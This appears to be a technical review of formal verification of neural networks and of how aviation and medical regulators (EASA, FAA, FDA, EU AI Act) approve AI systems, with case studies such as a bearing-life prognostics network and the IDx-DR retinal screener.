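A verifier could write out its proof for a separate program to check. To prove y ≤ 1.5 for the small network above, it would list the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, with the calculation that gives y ≤ 1 in each. The checker would confirm that the two cases cover every x and that the arithmetic is right. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the cases, so a bug in the search could not make the checker accept a false proof. The checker can also be simple enough to verify in a language such as Dafny.

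Kaulen and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. These proofs can be very long because each split adds a case to record. A checked proof may still assume that the network uses exact arithmetic.

Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, check the mathematical rules that verifiers use. One such rule gives an upper limit for a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u:

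ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Their program, ProveSound, uses a solver to check whether a rule can exclude a value that a network could produce. If a developer had written z in place of z − l, the solver could return the counterexample l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1, where the faulty limit is 0.5 but the ReLU's output is 1. A successful check applies to networks of any structure. However, developers must write their rules in a special language, and ProveSound does not examine the code of existing verifiers, so programming errors like those in Leino and colleagues' certifier could remain.

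### Verifying the code itself

General software verifiers can analyse a network's code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows why rounding can matter, using the activation function x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, the function never falls as x grows, but in float32 it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

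A fault of this kind could break the rule that more insulin must never raise predicted glucose. Kushner and colleagues' network, which restricts the signs of its weights, should be safe from it. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so additions, multiplications by fixed weights and ReLUs all remain monotonic, as long as the software adds in the same order each time.

Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 weights and biases. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer. Counterexamples usually carried over to code. Of 208 competition problems with known violations, all but two still had a violation after translation into C.

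Quantization can avoid some of these difficulties. It stores weights and intermediate values as whole-number multiples of a small step, and sums of whole numbers are the same in any order unless they exceed the largest number the format can hold. Szász and colleagues mention this fixed-point arithmetic as a promising route to proofs that hold in deployment. But quantization changes the network. With steps of 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.337 becomes 0.34. Developers must therefore verify the quantized version, which may also be less accurate than the original.

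For networks with few inputs, the grid method from the collision-avoidance work avoids the problem altogether if engineers run it on the final chip.

### Same training, different proofs

Two networks trained in the same way can differ greatly in how much a verifier can prove about them. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks to read handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in pictures of Mars. Within each group, the networks differed only in their random seed, the number that determines random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Le and Cao then used α,β-CROWN to try to prove local robustness for 100 images per network, allowing five minutes per image.

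| Images | Allowed change per pixel | Average share proved robust | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracy of the digit networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. The study's design partly explains the contrast. Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy, and they chose perturbation sizes at which the average share falls steeply, where differences between networks show most. Some networks may simply have been harder to verify within five minutes. None was trained for provable robustness, and such training might reduce the variation. Even so, a gap of up to 83 points between networks of nearly equal accuracy deserves attention.

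A developer could train several networks and keep the one with the most proofs. Those proofs would be valid, but the network might do less well on other images. Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves and compared the results. For digits, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.97. For Mars, it fell as low as 0.31, though chance may explain some of that because each half had only 50 images. The developer should therefore choose the network on one set of images and report its robustness on another.

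A certificate covers only one set of weights. If a hospital retrains a classifier on newer scans, the old proofs no longer apply, even if the classifier's accuracy stays the same. A proved control envelope stays valid after retraining, and a program can recheck sign limits like those in the glucose network almost instantly, but most other results need a new run of the verifier. For Dutta and colleagues' artificial pancreas, 15 patients would require 45 sets of proofs, and new ones each time the networks were retrained on more recent data.

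## Approval of aircraft software and medical devices

A manufacturer cannot put a neural network into an airliner or a clinic until a regulator accepts the evidence for it, however strong a formal proof is, and neither sector requires such a proof. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) are still deciding what evidence to accept, and EASA has tried formal verification in a joint project with industry. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already authorises AI devices, mainly on their measured performance.

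### Why the usual software rules do not fit

Aircraft software normally follows the DO-178C standard. Engineers write requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and run tests until they have exercised the code thoroughly. Code that no test reaches may indicate a missing requirement or a function that no requirement calls for.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why requirements tracing and test coverage fail for neural networks. No single weight implements a requirement, so engineers have nothing to trace. Every input passes through the whole network, so a single test can reach 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing about the network's behaviour.

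The amount of evidence required depends on the design assurance level, which ranges from A to E. A failure could be catastrophic at level A, would have minor consequences at level D, and would not affect safety at level E.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's approach is learning assurance, a planned set of activities intended to give adequate confidence in a trained network. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network meets its requirements, performs well on new inputs and tolerates disturbances.

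Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V. The left side descends from requirements to detailed design, and the right side climbs back through tests at each level. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean added a second V for data and training, which turned the drawing into a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe its steps, which are roughly these:

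1. Set the requirements for the system and for the network's part in it.
2. Collect and label data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Choose candidate designs, performance measures and the training setup.
4. Train the networks and select the best one.
5. Evaluate it on the test set, which had no part in training or selection.
6. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's hardware.
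7. Check the converted network's speed, memory use and performance.
8. Check independently that the data met the requirements and that developers used them correctly.
9. Verify the whole system against its requirements.

Formal verification can contribute to steps 5 and 7. A proof from step 5 covers only the trained network, so developers must also show that the conversion in step 6 preserves the property, despite the rounding problems described in the previous section.

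Steps 2 and 8 depend on the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system should work. For a network that monitors a bearing, these might include ranges of load, speed, temperature and vibration, which can also serve as the input condition of a specification. For a camera, the domain might include "light rain at dusk". A test team can photograph those conditions, but the phrase does not define a set of inputs that a verifier can check.

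According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA sets objectives for the operational design domain and related concepts, but there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools or methods developers should use to meet them.

### A network that predicts how long a bearing will last

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, worked with EASA to find out where formal methods could fit into this process. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, published in April 2023, presents the results. The test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground to replace bearings when they are worn instead of at fixed intervals, and the network plays no part in steering the aircraft. An error could leave a worn bearing in service or cause a good one to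 be replaced too early.

The network's input is a series of measurements over time. Twenty measurements at each of 20 moments, for example, would give 400 inputs. The output is a single number, the estimated remaining life. Collins also supplied three networks of this type to the annual VNN-COMP competition. Ladner and colleagues list them as having 400 to 800 inputs and 60,000 to 262,000 weights and biases, several times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

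The competition uses three kinds of specification:

| Property | Inputs covered | Requirement on the estimated life |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 2 to 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40% around a test point | changes little |
| Monotonicity | inputs shift in one direction by 5% to 20% from a test point | does not move the wrong way |
| If-then | inputs lie within stated ranges | lies within an expected range |

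Stability is what earlier sections called local robustness, applied to a number instead of a label. Let x be a recorded input, S the set of inputs that may vary and δ_i the largest change in input i. The specification can be written as

for all x′: |x′_i − x_i| ≤ δ_i for i in S, and x′_i = x_i for every other i ⇒ |N(x′) − N(x)| ≤ ε.

For monotonicity, suppose that higher readings mean more wear. Then higher readings must never lengthen the estimated life:

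for all x′: x_i ≤ x′_i ≤ x_i + δ_i for i in S, and x′_i = x_i for every other i ⇒ N(x′) ≤ N(x).

The stability and monotonicity requirements can conflict if engineers choose the limits badly. Suppose a model estimates the remaining life as 1,000 − 4v hours, where v is the vibration level. At v = 100, the estimate is 600 hours. A 5% change in v moves it by 20 hours, and a 40% change moves it by 160. If the largest allowed change in the estimate, ε, is 25 hours, the model meets the stability requirement for 5% changes in v but not for 40% changes. But a bearing that vibrates 40% more may be close to failure, and a good model should lower its estimate sharply. The stability limit should therefore match the sensor's error, while the monotonicity property can cover larger changes that reflect real wear.

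### How Collins checked the properties

Engineers would like both properties to hold everywhere in the operational design domain. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) checks them locally instead, in the neighbourhoods of individual points in the test data. This makes the problem small enough for existing verifiers.

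They then combined abstract interpretation, the family of proof techniques that includes bound propagation, with simulations that search for violations.

The competition results illustrate why the combination helps. In 2026, 62 questions asked whether a property held for the Collins networks, and it held in 45 cases and failed in 17. CORA proved all 45 true properties but found none of the 17 counterexamples. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, found all 17 counterexamples but reported only one of the 45 true properties as proved. Seven other tools, including nnenum, NNV and α,β-CROWN, answered all 62 questions correctly, with an average time limit of just under six minutes per question.

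Some of the 17 violations may come from tests that allowed changes larger than any real sensor error, because the totals combine all three kinds of property and Collins deliberately varied the size of the changes. The violations therefore do not necessarily mean that the networks are faulty, and an engineer would have to compare each counterexample with the physics of the bearing.

The 45 proofs are also limited in scope. In a stability check on a network with 400 inputs, at least 384 inputs stay fixed at their recorded values. This probably explains why such large networks were easy to verify, but the proof does not cover faults that disturb every sensor slightly, such as electrical interference. Kirov and colleagues left it to later work to test how well the local properties represent the global one and to calculate a limit on the error of that approximation.

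### Which objectives the proofs serve

EASA and Collins Aerospace matched formal methods to three groups of objectives in EASA's guidance: stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. The stability proofs address the stability objectives. The monotonicity and if-then properties presumably address compliance with intended behaviour, because they describe how a correct estimate should behave.

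Robustness has a narrower meaning here than in most verification research. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) distinguishes three questions about unintended behaviour. Generalisation concerns new inputs between the training examples, stability concerns small disturbances around those examples, and robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain. In an application to EASA, a "robustness proof" from the competition may therefore count as evidence of stability.

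The project also used statistical methods to check the quality of the data. EASA and Collins Aerospace did not recommend any particular tool and concluded that formal methods need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

### Where the aviation rules stand in 2026

EASA's current guidance for developers is a concept paper from March 2024. It covers AI that assists people (level 1) and AI that works with them in a team (level 2). In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue for comment, which extends the paper to advanced automation (level 3) and to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error.

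The binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

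Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none at levels A or B. A network that chooses manoeuvres to avoid a collision could easily fall outside these limits, because a wrong advisory can be catastrophic.

European and American standards bodies are also writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. It uses the W-shaped process and should do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first version in mid-2026, limited to levels C and D because the working group had not agreed on guidance for A and B. Later that summer, Christensen and colleagues still called the standard forthcoming. Kirov, who works on formal methods, predicts in the 2026 conference talk *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* that they will play a large role in machine learning on aircraft,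 though this does not show that the standard will require them.

The FAA starts from individual applications. In its 2024 roadmap, it favours existing procedures wherever they work and begins with low-risk uses. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Early approvals will cover only learned AI. When existing rules don't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on the necessary evidence in a document called an issue paper.

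Collins has completed this process for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice, so the function is at level D. Collins described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA accepted this as a way to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not list a formal proof among the evidence.

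The FAA has reservations about ED-324/ARP6983 because it concentrates on the development process and says less about the finished network. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the network:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- its behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
- its expected error
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
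- its sensitivity to changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

Formal verification fits the fifth item well because a stability proof gives an upper limit on how far the output can move. The FAA has also sponsored work on alternatives to detailed process rules. Paul, Prince and colleagues describe an approach that uses "overarching properties" to assess whether developers have defined the right behaviour, implemented it correctly and avoided unacceptable side effects. Their test case is a system that helps align an aircraft with a runway.

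Different FAA and EASA rules could force a manufacturer to prepare two sets of evidence. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that the two agencies agreed at their 2026 safety conference to work on harmonising approvals for advanced technology.

### A retinal scanner authorised by the FDA

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. It was the first authorised device to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image. A staff member photographs each eye twice, and the software refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in a year.

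The main evidence was a trial with 900 diabetic patients at 10 primary care sites. Experts at a separate reading centre established a reference diagnosis for 852 of them. The software gave a result for 819 of these patients (96%) and rejected the other patients' images as inadequate.

| Reference diagnosis | Patients | Correct results | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 198 | 173 | 87.4% |
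| Mild or no retinopathy | 621 | 556 | 89.5% |

The software therefore missed 25 patients who needed a specialist and referred 65 who did not. The detection rate was measured on 198 patients, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 92%.

The trial provides a different kind of evidence of robustness from a proof. The staff had no previous experience of retinal photography, so the images included ordinary variation in focus, alignment and lighting. The result shows how well the software coped with that variation on average, but does not guarantee that a slightly brighter photograph would have produced the same answer for any given patient. All the sites used the same model of camera, so the trial provides little evidence about other models.

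When it authorised IDx-DR, the FDA created a new category for retinal diagnostic software and set requirements for later devices in it. Developers must describe how the camera's characteristics affect performance, and their clinical data must measure how much results vary between users and between cameras. They must report confidence intervals, provide a training programme and test whether it works. They also need a protocol that defines which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but they do not have to provide a formal proof.

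For each patient in the trial, a verifier could have tried to prove that no change of exposure within a stated range would alter the result. Such proofs could support a limit on acceptable exposure or identify patients whose photographs staff should retake, but they would not have revealed the 25 missed patients.

### FDA guidance and the EU AI Act

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that covers them from design through clinical use. It recommends testing on data that are independent of the development data and represent the intended patients, and reporting results for relevant subgroups. It also recommends that developers explain how people will use the output and how the developers will monitor performance after release. Because these are recommendations, a developer may propose other evidence, including a proof.

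The FDA finalised separate guidance on planned changes in December 2024. A significant change to a device normally needs a new submission, but a developer can use a predetermined change control plan to get approval for certain changes in advance. The plan must describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks.

Formal verification could be useful in such a plan. The plan could require the developer to rerun the verifier after each retraining and reject any new version that falls below a set standard. For example, the developer might have to prove that a given brightness change would not alter the new network's diagnosis for at least 95% of a fixed set of scans. The developer would still have to repeat the accuracy tests.

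The EU AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment under the medical device rules. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Where appropriate, developers must also protect them against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act does not specify how large a disturbance a system must tolerate, and it does not require formal proof.

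The Act, as passed in 2024, applied the high-risk rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU Council gave final approval to a set of changes to the AI rules in June 2026, so the dates in the 2024 text are no longer reliable.

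Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, EASA has to take them into account in its own rules.

### What approval needs besides a robustness proof

A regulator first has to know why the specification is right, because a verifier checks a network against whatever limit an engineer enters. In the Collins example, a limit of 5% or 40% means little until someone compares it with the accuracy of the sensors and the consequences of a wrong estimate.

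The data must also represent the conditions of use, and no good general test for this exists. In the *MLEAP Final Report* for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, then tried existing methods on collision-avoidance tables, images and speech. None could isolate even some of these factors, so experts still had to interpret the results. Unrepresentative data also limit proofs around test points. If the data contain no bearings that fail because of corrosion, every local proof will concern bearings that wear in other ways.

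Accuracy on new patients, hospitals or aircraft is a separate property. It can be established only by comparing the network's outputs with correct answers, which come from expert diagnoses, inspections of worn parts or later events.

A network's safety depends on how people use its output as well as on how good the network is. A pilot can ignore a poor suggestion for cruising altitude, while a patient whom IDx-DR wrongly clears may wait a year for the next test. EASA therefore wants pilots and other users to get explanations they can act on, and the FDA required tests of how well staff learned to take retinal photographs.

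Conditions also change after approval, as sensors age and hospitals buy new scanners. In its guidance, EASA asks for data recording so that engineers can monitor the system and investigate accidents. Software can also override a neural network during operation. Cofer describes a Collins demonstration in which a monitor predicted the paths of two aircraft and could replace a network's avoidance plan with one from a backup planner. The tests included a deliberately defective network.

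### The case for statistical certification

Since approval depends so heavily on data, one could argue that it should rest on statistics alone. Suppose a network makes errors on 5% of 10,000 independent test cases. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives an upper limit on its true error rate that holds with probability 1 − α:

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

For n = 10,000 and α = 0.05, the added term is about 0.012, so the true error rate is at most 6.2% with 95% confidence. The calculation works for a network of any size and requires no mathematical description of a tumour or a runway. It can also cover the whole process, including the camera and its operator. The trial of IDx-DR measured how often the result is right, which is what patients and doctors most need to know.

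Formal verification also relies on statistics. If engineers draw 300 test points at random and prove that the network is stable around every one, they can say with 95% confidence that it is stable around at least 99% of points drawn the same way. Each proof is certain, but extending the result from the 300 points to the others is an ordinary statistical estimate and needs representative data. This applies to Collins' approach of replacing a global property with local ones.

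### The reply from advocates of formal methods

Christensen and colleagues argue that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, because a finite test set cannot establish correct behaviour over a large input space. EASA asks for evidence of stability and robustness throughout the operational design domain, including its rare and extreme cases.

The argument for formal verification is strongest where failures must be extremely rare. If n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure of a system on a large aircraft at most about once per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. For a failure with major but not catastrophic effects, the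 usual limit is one per 100,000 hours, which the same fleet could demonstrate in about five weeks.

This helps explain why the two sectors treat evidence differently. A screening test that misses one patient in eight can still be useful if many patients would otherwise go unscreened. A trial of a few hundred people can measure that miss rate, but no practical trial can measure a rate of one in a billion.

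Statistical limits also assume that future cases resemble the tested ones. They do not cover an attacker who searches for a harmful input, and a single rare situation hardly affects the average. Cofer describes how the verifier Marabou was used to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Engineers can investigate such a result even if the situation never appeared in their tests.

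More advanced statistical theory doesn't remove these difficulties. EASA's objectives call for measurable limits on how much worse a network may perform on new data than on its training data. Some theories estimate this difference from the size of the network's weights, but Galibert and colleagues warn that some of these measures give better scores to networks that do worse on new data.

The objection to finite testing does not apply when a network has few inputs and the system rounds them to a grid, because engineers can then test every possible case, as Christensen and colleagues do with their safety nets. Cofer accepts very dense testing, mathematical reasoning and formal methods as alternative ways to rule out unintended behaviour in simple networks.

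Cofer proposes starting with two kinds of network. Low-criticality networks could gain approval mainly through tests of the finished software, as the cruising-altitude network did. Networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could in principle be used even at level A, given full learning assurance and a justification that they have no unintended behaviour. EASA's initial limits are stricter, since they exclude levels A and B however simple the network is.

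Neither proof nor testing is enough for a large vision network whose failure could be catastrophic, such as one that lands an aircraft without a pilot or an independent backup. Its inputs are too numerous and too hard to specify for a useful proof over the whole operational design domain, and the permitted failure rate is too low to confirm by testing. Developers can reduce the network's criticality by adding other instruments or a simpler backup, so that a single wrong output does not cause an accident. Regulators could then permit a failure rate high enough to measure in tests, but someone would have to show that the network and its backup do not fail under the same conditions.
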